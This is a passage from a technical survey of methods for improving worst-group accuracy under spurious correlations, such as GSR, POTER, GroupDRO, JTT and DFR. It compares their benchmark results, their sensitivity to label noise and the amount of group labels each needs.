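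Holstege and colleagues then optimised the weights for five existing methods of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The target accuracy measure improved significantly at the 10% level in 12 of the 15 cases, but by more than one point in only five. On CelebA, the gain was largest when they used about a tenth of the data. It was smaller at a twentieth, probably because the weights had begun to overfit the small validation set. Most of these methods need a group label for every training example, so they cannot be used when the large set has no group labels.

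### GSR, step by step

Group-robust Sample Reweighting (GSR) gives each example its own weight and needs no group labels for the large set. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, describe the following procedure:

1. Set aside a random 10% of the large set. Train the whole network on the other 90% with ERM, then freeze everything except the last layer.
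2. Divide the group-labelled examples into a target set, which will determine the weights, and a validation set for choosing the final model.
3. Give all the held-out examples equal weight and fit a new last layer to them.
4. Measure the loss of each group in the target set. Multiply each group's priority $\gamma_g$ by $\exp(L_g/\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ controls how quickly priorities change, and rescale the priorities to sum to 1.
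5. For each held-out example $i$ and group $g$, calculate the influence $I_{i,g}$, which is the rate at which the group's loss changes as the example's weight increases.
6. Lower the weights of examples that increase the prioritised losses and raise the weights of those that reduce them:

$$w_i \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; w_i-\beta\sum_g \gamma_g I_{i,g}\Big)$$

7. Rescale the weights to sum to 1 and go back to fitting the last layer. After 50 to 100 rounds, keep the last layer with the lowest worst-group loss on the validation set.

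The priorities prevent the method from switching abruptly between groups when the model does badly on several of them. The step size $\beta$ controls how far the weights move in each round. The weights have to apply to held-out examples because a network learns almost nothing from an example it already fits perfectly, whatever the example's weight.

### The influence formula

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. At the best last layer for the current weights, the weighted gradients of all the examples and the penalty on large weights cancel out. Raising $w_i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ upsets this balance by $\varepsilon\nabla\ell_i$. The parameters then have to move by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ to restore it, which changes the loss of group $g$ at the rate

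$$I_{i,g} = -\,\nabla L_g^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, including the penalty. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The inverse Hessian accounts for how the same push moves the parameters further in directions where the loss curves less.

For example, take a model with two parameters, where the loss has curvature 4 along the first and 0.5 along the second. Example A has the gradient $(2, 0)$, example B has $(0, 1)$, and the worst group's loss has $(1, 1)$. The influence of A is $-2/4=-0.5$ and that of B is $-1/0.5=-2$, so extra weight on B reduces the group's loss four times as fast as the same extra weight on A. Without the inverse Hessian, the values would be $-2$ and $-1$, and A would wrongly seem better.

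Restricting training to the last layer makes the formula exact. The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier with a squared penalty on its weights has a single minimum, and its Hessian is always invertible. Neither is guaranteed for a whole network. The last layer's Hessian is also small enough to compute. For two classes and ResNet-50 embeddings, it has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes, whereas Qiao and colleagues estimate that the full network's Hessian would need two petabytes. All 100 rounds on Waterbirds took under five minutes.

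"Exact" applies only to very small changes in the weights. GSR takes larger steps and may not find the best weights. It also estimates the group losses from a limited target set.

### MAPLE's one-step approximation

An earlier method, MAPLE, learns weights for training the entire network. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning*, avoid the Hessian by considering only the last step of training. The influence then becomes proportional to

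$$-\nabla L^{\top}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

where $L$ is the loss they want to reduce. This favours training examples whose gradients point the same way as the gradient of $L$, but it ignores curvature and everything that happened earlier in training. On Waterbirds and CelebA, $L$ was the average loss on the worst 20% of validation examples, which requires no group labels to calculate.

On CelebA, MAPLE raised blond men's share of the total weight from 0.85% to about 20%. Non-blond men also ended at about 20%, and each group of women at about 30%. (The paper gives blond men's starting share as 0.085%, but 1,387 of 162,770 images is 0.85%.) As in the regression analysis, the best result came from unequal group weights.

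Zhou and colleagues argue that learning example weights causes less overfitting than training on the validation examples directly, because a dataset has far fewer examples than a network has parameters. This argument does not apply to GSR, which on CelebA adjusts 16,277 weights to train a last layer with about 4,100 parameters. Qiao and colleagues found overfitting when they used the same examples as both the target set and the validation set.

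### Results with large and small numbers of group labels

The table shows the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, that Qiao and colleagues report. CivilComments has 16 groups. "GSR, no Hessian" uses MAPLE's approximation but retrains only the last layer.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
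| MAPLE | 91.7 | 88.0 | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| GSR, no Hessian | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 |

GSR's average lead of one point over DFR comes almost entirely from MultiNLI. The two methods tie on Waterbirds, and DFR is slightly ahead on CelebA. GSR also does better on MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats (mostly indoors) and dogs (mostly outdoors), scoring 78.2% compared with 71.4%. However, its MetaShift results vary by 4.0 points between runs. Like DFR, GSR lowers average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.9% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 85.9% on CivilComments.

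The Waterbirds result is impressive given how few minority examples GSR used. A random tenth of the training set contains only about six waterbirds on land, while DFR trained on 133 from the validation set. GSR can also give high weights to useful images from other groups. One of its five highest-weighted images had a background with features of both land and water. Its background label put it in a majority group, but Qiao and colleagues consider it a minority example.

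Including the Hessian improved all four results, by 0.7 to 5.4 points. It made almost no difference in a test on coloured digits with a very small network, where GSR reached 91.2% with the Hessian and 91.1% without it. When Qiao and colleagues reweighted the whole of that network, they got 94.1% with the exact Hessian but 80.2% with a crude approximation, which was slightly worse than ERM. A developer who can't compute the Hessian accurately may therefore do better leaving it out.

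These results all rely on many group labels. The target sets ranged from 600 examples on Waterbirds to over 40,000 on MultiNLI, and the validation sets were about as large. A developer with ten examples per group would have to use five to set the weights and five to choose the model. The evidence for DISPEL with so few labels is much stronger.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), the loss-based method that uses group labels only for tuning, may need far fewer labels. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) reports that AFR achieved nearly its full improvement with five labelled Waterbirds images, while DFR overfitted the same images and did worse than ERM. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR as the number of labels grew. The Waterbirds result is more favourable than the one Yang and colleagues list for about 60 labels.

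A weight of zero removes an example. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) use this all-or-nothing approach in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*. Their method, D3M, removes the training examples that contribute most to errors on minority groups, usually only a small part of the data.

### POTER, step by step

POTER (Jo et al., October 2026) sets the weights before any training on the task. It compares the large set with a reference set of group-labelled examples and gives more weight to the kinds of images the large set has too few of.

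1. Compute embeddings of all the images with a general pre-trained network, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.
2. Build the reference set. For Waterbirds, it normally consists of the 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set. The majority groups are left out.
3. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training distribution onto the reference distribution. This is called optimal transport.
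4. Use the solution to calculate a score $f_i$ for each training example, and convert the scores into weights.
5. Train the whole network once, sampling the training examples in proportion to their weights.

In the transport problem, each of the $n_k$ training examples in a class has a mass of $1/n_k$, and each of the $m_k$ reference examples can receive a mass of $1/m_k$. Each unit of mass moved from training example $i$ to reference example $j$ adds $c_{ij}$, the squared distance between their embeddings, to the objective. Keeping the classes separate prevents a landbird on water from being matched with a waterbird just because both have water behind them.

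The scores come from the dual form of the problem, which has the same optimal value:

$$\max_{f,h}\;\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i f_i+\frac{1}{m_k}\sum_j h_j \quad\text{subject to } f_i+h_j\le c_{ij}$$

The values $f_i$ and $h_j$ are called dual potentials. A high $f_i$ means that extra mass on example $i$ would make the transport more expensive, either because the example is unlike anything in the reference set or because too many similar examples compete for the same room. POTER turns the potentials into weights with

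$$w_i=\frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-f_j/\tau)}$$

A small $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the examples with the lowest potentials, and a large $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal. POTER then gives both classes the same total weight and limits the largest individual weights. (The paper sets $\tau$ to a multiple of the median potential, but it also describes standardising the potentials by their median. If that sets the median to zero, the rule for $\tau$ cannot work as written, so a developer should check the published code.)

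### A three-example weighting

Suppose the training set has three waterbirds. A and B are on water, and C is in a dark forest. The reference set has two waterbirds on land, R against pale bamboo that looks a little like water and S in a dark forest. The costs are:

| | To R | To S |
|---|---|---|
| A (water) | 1 | 4 |
| B (water) | 1 | 4 |
| C (forest) | 4 | 1 |

Each training image has a mass of 1/3, and each reference image has room for 1/2. A and B are both closer to R than to S, but their combined mass is 2/3, so 1/6 has to go to S. All of C goes to S.

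One solution to the dual problem is $f=(4, 4, 1)$ with $h=(-3, 0)$. Both forms of the problem then have the value 1.5, so the solution is optimal. With $\tau=3$, the exponentials are 0.264, 0.264 and 0.717, so the weights are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The forest image counts almost three times as much as either water image, even though all three are at distance 1 from their nearest reference image.

A method that used only nearest neighbours would weight all three equally. When Jo and colleagues replaced the potentials with distances to the nearest reference images on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%, so the method depends on the competition for room in the reference set.

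### Benchmark results for POTER

POTER reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds, 90.4% on CelebA and 71.0% on CivilComments, compared with 62.6%, 47.7% and 58.6% for ERM. On coloured digits with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, POTER reached 72.5% and ERM 3.4%.

Jo and colleagues report the best Waterbirds result among methods that use only validation group labels, but their comparison omits the standard version of DFR, which scored two points higher on that dataset. On CelebA, POTER scores about two points higher than standard DFR.

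The Waterbirds weights are far from balanced between groups. Multiplying each group's average weight by its size shows that landbirds on water get about 52% of their class's total weight, up from 5% before weighting, but waterbirds on land get only about 22% of theirs.

Computing the potentials took less than five seconds even on the largest dataset. But POTER trains a new network instead of repairing the existing one, and each setting the developer tries requires another full training run. On Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues searched eight combinations of $\tau$ and the weight limit, which would mean eight runs. A developer could also use POTER's weights to retrain only the last layer of an existing model, but they did not report results for this.

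### What the Waterbirds runs say about group labels

Jo and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment with less information about the groups.

| Reference set | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 599 minority examples | 90.9 |
| A random quarter of them (about 150) | 91.1 |
| A random tenth (about 60) | 89.8 |
| Entire validation set, no group labels | 89.3 |

Jo and colleagues kept all other settings the same in the run with about 60 reference examples, so they still chose the model by its worst-group accuracy on the full validation set of 1,199 images. Measuring that accuracy requires group labels for the whole set, so the run does not show that 60 group labels are enough.

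The last run used no group labels for the reference set or for choosing the model. However, the two backgrounds are equally common within each class of the Waterbirds validation set, and POTER treats each class separately, so the entire set is an almost perfectly balanced reference. Choosing the model by average accuracy also works unusually well here, because a model that relies only on the background would get half of the validation images wrong.

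If the validation set were as skewed as the training data, the reference and training distributions would be nearly the same within each class, so nothing would lead POTER to favour the minority groups. A model that relied only on the background would still average 95% accuracy on that validation set. The near-balanced validation set therefore probably explains almost all of the improvement over ERM in the run without group labels. Jo and colleagues also say that the balance likely helped.

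Last-layer retraining with balanced classes also benefited from this balance on Waterbirds, but it did much worse than DFR on CelebA. This difference is not visible in the average LaBonte and colleagues report over four datasets, which is 94% of DFR's performance. Running POTER without group labels on CelebA would be a much better test.

### Wrong class labels in the large set

Weighting examples by their loss can make the model learn from wrong labels, because mislabelled examples also tend to have a high loss.

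GSR avoids this problem by using clean group-labelled examples to set the weight of each training example. Raising the weight of a mislabelled image usually increases the loss on the target set, so GSR lowers the image's weight. Qiao and colleagues changed up to 40% of the class labels in the held-out set and found only a slight drop in worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, almost all of the mislabelled minority images got weights close to zero. But the wrong labels affected only the last layer, since the rest of the network had trained on the other 90% of the data with its original labels.

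Jo and colleagues ran a harder test, with wrong labels throughout the training set. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent when 0%, 10% or 30% of all training labels are wrong. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours. END uses the model's uncertainty to look for examples without spurious features, and trains the full network twice.

| Method | Waterbirds 0% | 10% | 30% | CelebA 0% | 10% | 30% |
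|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO, all group labels | 90.6 | 72.9 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 66.9 | 54.8 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 69.4 | 58.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

POTER does not use the model's losses, which helps explain why it did much better than GroupDRO and AFR. A landbird labelled as a waterbird tends to be far from the real waterbirds in the reference set, so it gets a low weight. At 30% noise on CelebA, though, END was nearly as accurate as POTER. On CivilComments, POTER, AFR and KNN-RAD all scored about 63% at that noise level.

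For these tests, Jo and colleagues also changed the reference set to include equal numbers of majority and minority examples in each class. They did not compare this set with the usual minority-only one under the same noise. A developer who does not know how the labelling errors are distributed would have trouble choosing between the two.

### Errors confined to minority groups

Labelling errors do more damage when they affect the minority groups. If someone labels a waterbird in a forest as a landbird, the image supports the spurious correlation instead of contradicting it.

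Jo and colleagues changed labels only in the minority groups, using the usual reference set. When 60% of these labels were wrong, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA, while KNN-RAD's fell to 7.5% and 63.7%. KNN-RAD corrects an example's label by comparing it with its neighbours, which stops working when most of them are mislabelled too.

On Waterbirds, POTER reached 86.4% when 30% of the labels in the minority groups were wrong, or about 72 labels. It reached 85.3% when 30% of the labels in all groups were wrong, or about 1,440 labels, of which again about 72 were in the minority groups. The roughly 1,370 extra errors in the majority groups therefore seem to have done little harm, although the two experiments used different reference sets.

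On CelebA, label errors in the majority groups can still matter. Worst-group accuracy was 87.6% with 30% label noise only among blond men, but 78.2% with the same noise rate in all groups. The non-blond class is so large that a 30% error rate moves about 41,600 of its images into the blond class, where they outnumber the 17,000 correctly labelled ones.

### Errors in the reference set, and where to take care

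The group-labelled examples need more accurate labels than the large set because they determine the weights of the examples in it. When Jo and colleagues gave 10%, 20% and 30% of the Waterbirds reference examples the wrong class, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.9%, 85.7% and 82.5%.

When 30% of the reference labels are wrong, about 180 in all, POTER loses 8.4 points. It loses only 5.6 points from roughly 1,440 wrong labels in the training set. Wrong reference labels are so harmful partly because the classes differ in size. About 140 of the 466 landbirds are labeled as waterbirds, while only 93 real waterbirds keep their label, so landbirds make up 60% of the waterbird reference. Even a 5% error rate would make about 16% of the waterbird reference wrong.

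Wrong attribute labels can contaminate a reference set in the same way. Suppose a developer searches 1,000 waterbirds for the 50 on land and gets the background wrong 10% of the time. The search would return 45 waterbirds on land and 95 on water, so 68% of the supposed minority examples would be wrong. This risk doesn't show up in the Waterbirds validation set because its backgrounds are balanced. Even reference examples chosen from it at random would be half minority examples.

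Qiao and colleagues recommend spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the target set. The most efficient check is for a second person to review every example that the first annotator assigned to a minority group. In the example above, the second person would review 140 images instead of 1,000 and would catch most of the errors that matter. The same person should also confirm the class labels, starting with the smaller class.

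If any budget is left, the developer can next look for likely minority examples in the large set and check their class labels. GSR's weights may help find errors, since an image that seems to belong to a minority group but has a weight near zero may well be mislabelled. Checking random majority examples is less urgent, unless one class is so much larger than the other that its mislabelled examples could outnumber the smaller class.

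## Comparison with training on full group labels

If every bird image in the training set had a label for its background, a developer could train on all the groups directly and would not need a separate balanced set. Researchers usually treat the accuracy of such training as the target for methods that use fewer labels. On the standard benchmarks, training with a few dozen group-labelled examples now comes within about two points of that accuracy, but only with new data and many more group labels for tuning.

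### GroupDRO and subsampling

GroupDRO looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest possible loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_q\;\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, and the group weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Jumping from one group to another at every step would make training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues change the weights gradually:

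$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

After each update, the network takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, waterbirds on land have a loss of 2, the other three groups each have a loss of 0.2, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After one update, waterbirds on land have 29% of the weight. If the losses stayed the same, that share would reach 67% after ten updates.

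This scheme can fail if a large network memorises the 56 waterbirds on land. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the group weights make hardly any difference, and the model may do little better than ERM on new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined GroupDRO with either an unusually strong penalty on large network weights or early stopping. Both leave some training error, and the group weights influence which groups it falls on.

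SUBG, a simpler method, discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, then trains the whole network on the rest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA images, so about 95% of the Waterbirds group labels are used only to decide which images to discard. Xue and colleagues list worst-group accuracies for SUBG of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, only 2.3 and 3.3 points below GroupDRO.

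A newer method, SCER (*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*), computes the average embedding of each group and uses these averages to add a penalty to the worst-group loss. The difference between the averages for two backgrounds within a class gives a spurious direction, and the difference between the averages for two classes on the same background gives a core direction. The penalty discourages the last layer from using the spurious direction and encourages it to use the core one.

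Full group labels can't make up for a lack of examples from minority groups. On coloured digits, as the strength of the spurious correlation rose from 80% to 99%, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.1% to 38.7% for GroupDRO and from 73.6% to 56.0% for SCER.

### Just Train Twice and its successors

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels to train. It first trains an ERM model and collects the set $E$ of training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model with a larger weight $\lambda$ on those examples:

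$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i$$

In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured how well this finds the worst group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, using embeddings from a CLIP ResNet-50. The set $E$ contained 44 of the 56 waterbirds on land (78.6%), and they made up 24.1% of its roughly 183 images. Some of the other images are probably landbirds on water, which should also get extra weight.

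The first model must make mistakes on its own training data, or $E$ would be empty, so the developer has to choose how long to train it. The developer also has to choose $\lambda$. The published experiments used group labels on the validation set to guide both choices. Automatic feature reweighting and most other methods that train without group labels were also tuned with validation group labels.

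Several recent methods try to manage with less supervision:

- MARLA comes from Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. It gives more weight to held-out examples that the ERM model is likely to get wrong, finds the few directions in which their embeddings vary most, and corrects the class scores only along those directions. Without this restriction, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.0% instead of 90.1%.
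- NSF comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*. It treats an example as a minority example if its embedding is closer to the other class's average than to its own. It then estimates what each class average would be with balanced groups, rescales the embedding entries to bring examples closer to it, and fits a new last layer.
- PPA, the method of Zhu and colleagues, removes the directions that correspond to the class names from CLIP's image embeddings. A classifier trained on the rest has to rely more on things like the background, so its mistakes point to minority examples. PPA then trains a linear classifier on the inferred groups, with a correction for their sizes.
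- ProME, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, trains a network without group labels and saves several versions along the way. It fits a group-balanced last layer to each version on the validation set and keeps the best.

Wang and colleagues also list results for XRM, which infers groups without any group labels and passes them to GroupDRO.

### Accuracy against labels used

The table separates three uses of group labels: fitting the model, tuning its settings, and selecting the final version. "All" means the whole training set. "Val." means the validation set, which has 1,199 images for Waterbirds, 19,867 for CelebA and about 45,180 comments for CivilComments. The last three columns of figures give worst-group accuracy in per cent. Unless noted otherwise in the final column, the image network is a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, the text network is BERT, and the method fits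 its model to the usual training data.

| Method | Fit | Tune | Select | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | All | Val. | Val. | 91.4 | 88.9 | 69.9 | |
| GroupDRO, re-run | All | Val. | Val. | 78.6 | 89.0 | 70.6 | Other implementation |
| GroupDRO on CLIP | All | Val. | Val. | 90.8 | 88.3 | – | Frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| SUBG | All | Val. | Val. | 89.1 | 85.6 | – | |
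| SCER | All | Val. | Val. | 91.2 | 91.4 | 74.0 | |
| DFR | Val. | Val. | None | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 | Last layer fitted on validation data |
| ProME | Val. | Val. | Val. | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | Last layer fitted on validation data |
| DISPEL | 10 per group (20 on CivilComments) | Half of val. | Half of val. | 89.4 | 86.6 | 70.0 | Last layer fitted on validation data |
| JTT | None | Val. | Val. | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 | |
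| PPA | None | Val. | Val. | 87.2 | 90.4 | – | Frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| MARLA | None | Val. | Val. | 90.7 | 85.0 | 72.9 | Holds out 20% of training data |
| MARLA | None | None | None | 90.1 | 82.8 | 71.6 | Holds out 20% of training data |
| JTT, re-run | None | None | None | 71.2 | 48.3 | 51.0 | Other implementation |
| NSF | None | None | None | 91.1 | 84.3 | 79.5 | Fitted on validation data |
| XRM with GroupDRO | None | None | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 | |

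GSR and POTER, which use validation group labels to weight the training examples, are in the same range as DFR and GroupDRO.

### What full labels still buy

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues best isolates the value of the labels. Using a CLIP ResNet-50, they replaced PPA's inferred groups with the true ones and changed nothing else. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.8% on Waterbirds, from 91.1% to 91.5% on CelebA, and from 90.8% to 91.3% on MetaShift, so the inferred groups were nearly as useful as the true ones.

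The choice of algorithm mattered more than having full group labels. On the same embeddings, GroupDRO with full labels reached only 75.1% on Waterbirds and 84.1% on CelebA, well below what PPA reached without full labels.

Full labels have a clearer advantage over a small balanced set when the balanced set adds no new data. Xue and colleagues also ran DISPEL with both datasets taken from the training data, so it learned from the same examples as GroupDRO. With ten examples per group, it reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 83.1% on CelebA, which is 2.2 and 5.8 points below GroupDRO. On CivilComments, with 20 per group, it was 1.3 points ahead. Taking the largest possible balanced set from CelebA widened the gap there to 8.1 points.

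With a small balanced set of held-out data, DISPEL comes within 2.0 points of GroupDRO on Waterbirds and 2.3 on CelebA, and matches it on CivilComments. The CelebA difference amounts to about four blond men in the test set, and SCER's 4.8-point lead over DISPEL on CelebA amounts to about nine. On MultiNLI, GroupDRO's published 77.7% is three points above DFR, but GSR reached 78.5% using group labels only for validation data, so closing that gap does not require a group label for every training example either.

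### Is the comparison fair?

DFR and ProME fit their last layers on validation examples, while GroupDRO uses those examples only for tuning. On Waterbirds, this gives DFR 133 additional images of waterbirds on land to train on. DFR's lead of 1.5 points over GroupDRO is therefore weak evidence that it is the better algorithm. A fairer test would add the validation images to GroupDRO's training data and tune both methods on a third set.

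NSF uses no group labels but has a similar advantage on Waterbirds, because it learns from the validation set, which is unusually balanced there. On CelebA, where the validation set lacks this balance, NSF reaches 84.3%, 4.6 points below GroupDRO.

Using group labels for tuning can hide an even larger difference. Gourabathina and colleagues re-ran JTT and chose its settings by worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy was 71.2% on Waterbirds, compared with the published 86.7%. On CelebA it was 48.3%, lower than the 57.6% of their ERM model. Part of the drop may come from the new implementation, but most of JTT's published advantage seems to depend on using group labels to choose its settings.

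MARLA lost much less without tuning labels: 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 2.2 on CelebA and 1.3 on CivilComments. It has only two main settings, and the data narrow down the range for both. (The results table in *Let Samples Speak* lists JTT and automatic feature reweighting as using no validation group labels, which is wrong. The error makes NSF look worse, because it compares NSF with competitors that had help.)

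Implementation can affect results as much as the choice of method. The GroupDRO re-run in the SCER comparison reached 78.6% on Waterbirds, 12.8 points below the usual figure, while its CelebA results matched the usual ones almost exactly. Even within one implementation, the published spread between GroupDRO runs is 1.1 points on Waterbirds, 2.3 on CelebA and 2.0 on CivilComments. Most gaps among the best methods on Waterbirds and CelebA are no larger than this spread.

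The same caution applies to ProME's first place. Wang and colleagues took the competing results from earlier papers with different protocols, and they say the comparison is not controlled. In their own matched runs on Waterbirds, most of the improvement evidently came from the group-balanced last layer. Variants of ProME's training stage differed by 12.2 points before the new last layer and by only 1.25 points after it. Removing the penalty meant to make the network robust left the final accuracy practically unchanged, at 90.7% compared with 90.3%.

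On CelebA, choosing among several saved versions also helped. A single version reached 86.9% after refitting, while the best of a set reached 89.3%.

The two results near 79% on CivilComments are harder to explain. Simple last-layer retraining reaches 80% to 82% on the version of the dataset with four groups, but only about 70% on the version with 16. Wang and colleagues say they used 16 groups. If NSF's figure comes from four merged groups, it does not improve on DFR.

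XRM casts the most doubt on the value of group labels. It averages 83.1% over the three datasets without using group labels, compared with 83.4% for GroupDRO. But its Waterbirds result is 3.3 points lower than GroupDRO's, and the published figures don't include the spread between runs.

### Average accuracy and computing cost

The next table gives average accuracy in per cent and what a developer has to train after obtaining an ERM model.

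| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.1 | 95.6 | 92.6 | None |
| GroupDRO | 93.5 | 92.9 | 88.9 | A whole network for each setting |
| JTT | 93.3 | 88.0 | 91.1 | A whole network for each setting |
| DISPEL, small balanced set | 93.6 | 90.1 | 89.5 | One linear layer for each setting |
| NSF | 95.7 | 88.7 | 87.2 | A rescaling and one linear layer |

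The corrected models lose some average accuracy, even when trained with full group labels. DISPEL loses about as much as GroupDRO on Waterbirds, slightly less on CivilComments and 2.8 points more on CelebA. MARLA is an exception on CelebA, where it averages 95.2% without group labels, practically the same as its ERM model, but its worst-group accuracy is six points below GroupDRO's.

Average accuracies from different papers are often not comparable. ERM averages 98.1% on Waterbirds in the table but 84.1% in the SCER paper. The higher figure is weighted by each group's share of the training data. The lower one is about what ERM would get if every test image counted equally, since half of the test images in each class show the bird on the unusual background.

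NSF takes much less computation than SCER or JTT. In the SCER experiments, each model trained for 5,000 steps on Waterbirds and 30,000 on CelebA, and every new setting requires another run of that length. With JTT, the developer also has to repeat the first stage after changing how long the first model trains. Once the embeddings were ready, NSF took two or three seconds on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and about 16 seconds on MultiNLI.

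For most developers, annotation will cost more than computing. Labeling all of CelebA by group requires inspecting about 800 times as many images as assembling a balanced set with ten examples per group.

### When nobody knows the attribute

Every method that uses group labels needs someone to first name the attribute that defines the groups. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that GroupDRO can do worse than ERM on a group missing from its list. For any division of the data into at least two groups, there is a group such that, if the developer leaves it out, either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups or some GroupDRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

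With two groups, this follows because ERM minimises a weighted sum of their losses. If training on the second group alone lowers that group's loss, the first group's loss must rise, or the sum would fall below ERM's minimum. With more than two groups, the loss need not rise on every omitted group.

Labels for one attribute can help with others, though in one experiment most of the improvement came from balancing the classes rather than from knowing the attribute. Gourabathina and colleagues trained GroupDRO on CivilComments with labels for a single identity and measured the worst accuracy over all identities. It was 66.7% when the labeled identity was Black, 62.9% for LGBTQ and 63.3% for Muslim, compared with 48.0% for ERM. Retraining the classifier with balanced classes, and using the group labels only for tuning, gave 62.8%, 63.1% and 61.5%.

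The same happened with CheXpert, a collection of over 200,000 chest X-rays. When only race or only gender was known, GroupDRO reached about 70% on the worst-performing combination of race and gender, and retraining with balanced classes reached about 71%.

Debiasing can also lower worst-group accuracy when a model has little bias to correct. On records of patients with acute coronary syndrome, ERM already had a worst-group accuracy of 91.1%. With age as the only known attribute, JTT lowered this to 86.4% and automatic feature reweighting to 84.0%.

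Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, offer a way to search for an unknown attribute in a finished model. Their method needs only held-out images with class labels:

1. Cut patches from the images that the model assigns to a class, and compute the network's internal activations for them. Break these down into about ten recurring patterns, or concepts, such as a bird's body or a stretch of sea.
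2. Take the images that the model wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts as members of the class. For each, calculate the small change in activations that would most reduce the error.
3. Look for concepts that this change tends to add to the wrongly rejected images and remove from the wrongly accepted ones.

When a biased model misclassifies a waterbird in a forest, the easiest way to correct the mistake is to add sea, because the bird already has the features of a waterbird, which makes sea a suspicious concept. Suppressing such concepts improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA, without any retraining.

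The method is better at finding backgrounds than gender. On CelebA, no concept had a correlation above 0.4 with the gender labels. Vitry and colleagues also chose the number of concepts and the cut-off score by checking the results against biases they already knew about. A developer could still use the method to list candidate attributes, look at the patches, and build a balanced set for any attributes that seem irrelevant to the task.

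### When correcting one attribute is not enough

Mertia and colleagues used UrbanCars, in which the background and an object are both spurious, to test methods that use a verbal description of an attribute to remove it from CLIP's embeddings. One of these methods, PRISM, uses a language model to identify attributes that are likely to be spurious and then learns to remove them.

A linear classifier on the uncorrected embeddings classified 38.7% of images correctly in the hardest group, where both attributes are correlated with the wrong class. PRISM lowered this to 3.2%. The language model was unlikely to identify the second attribute, because the dataset's creators had pasted the objects into the images. But when Mertia and colleagues supplied descriptions of both true attributes, accuracy with PRISM was still only 17.7%.

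The results suggest that the classifier switched from relying on one attribute to relying on the other. UrbanCars was designed to test for this "whac-a-mole" problem. The directions for background and object in CLIP's embedding space have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves a large part of the other.

However, accuracy with the correct descriptions fell by about 20 points both on images with a mismatched background and on images with a mismatched object. If the classifier had only exchanged one attribute for the other, accuracy should have improved on one of these sets. PRISM probably also removed information about the cars themselves, which Mertia and colleagues mention as another possible cause.

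Their own method requires no knowledge of the attributes. It selects pairs of training images from different classes with very similar embeddings. Of the 986 pairs it selected, 94.8% shared at least one spurious attribute, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. It then learns a linear map that pushes these pairs apart while pulling dissimilar images of the same class together. Accuracy in the hardest group rose to an average of 81.2% over three runs.

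The method's settings were chosen on a validation split, and the standard UrbanCars validation set has groups of equal size. That may have helped, as it does on Waterbirds. A developer with a balanced set can avoid relying on such methods by balancing both attributes at once, but finding examples then takes much more work.

### How much depends on the pre-trained model

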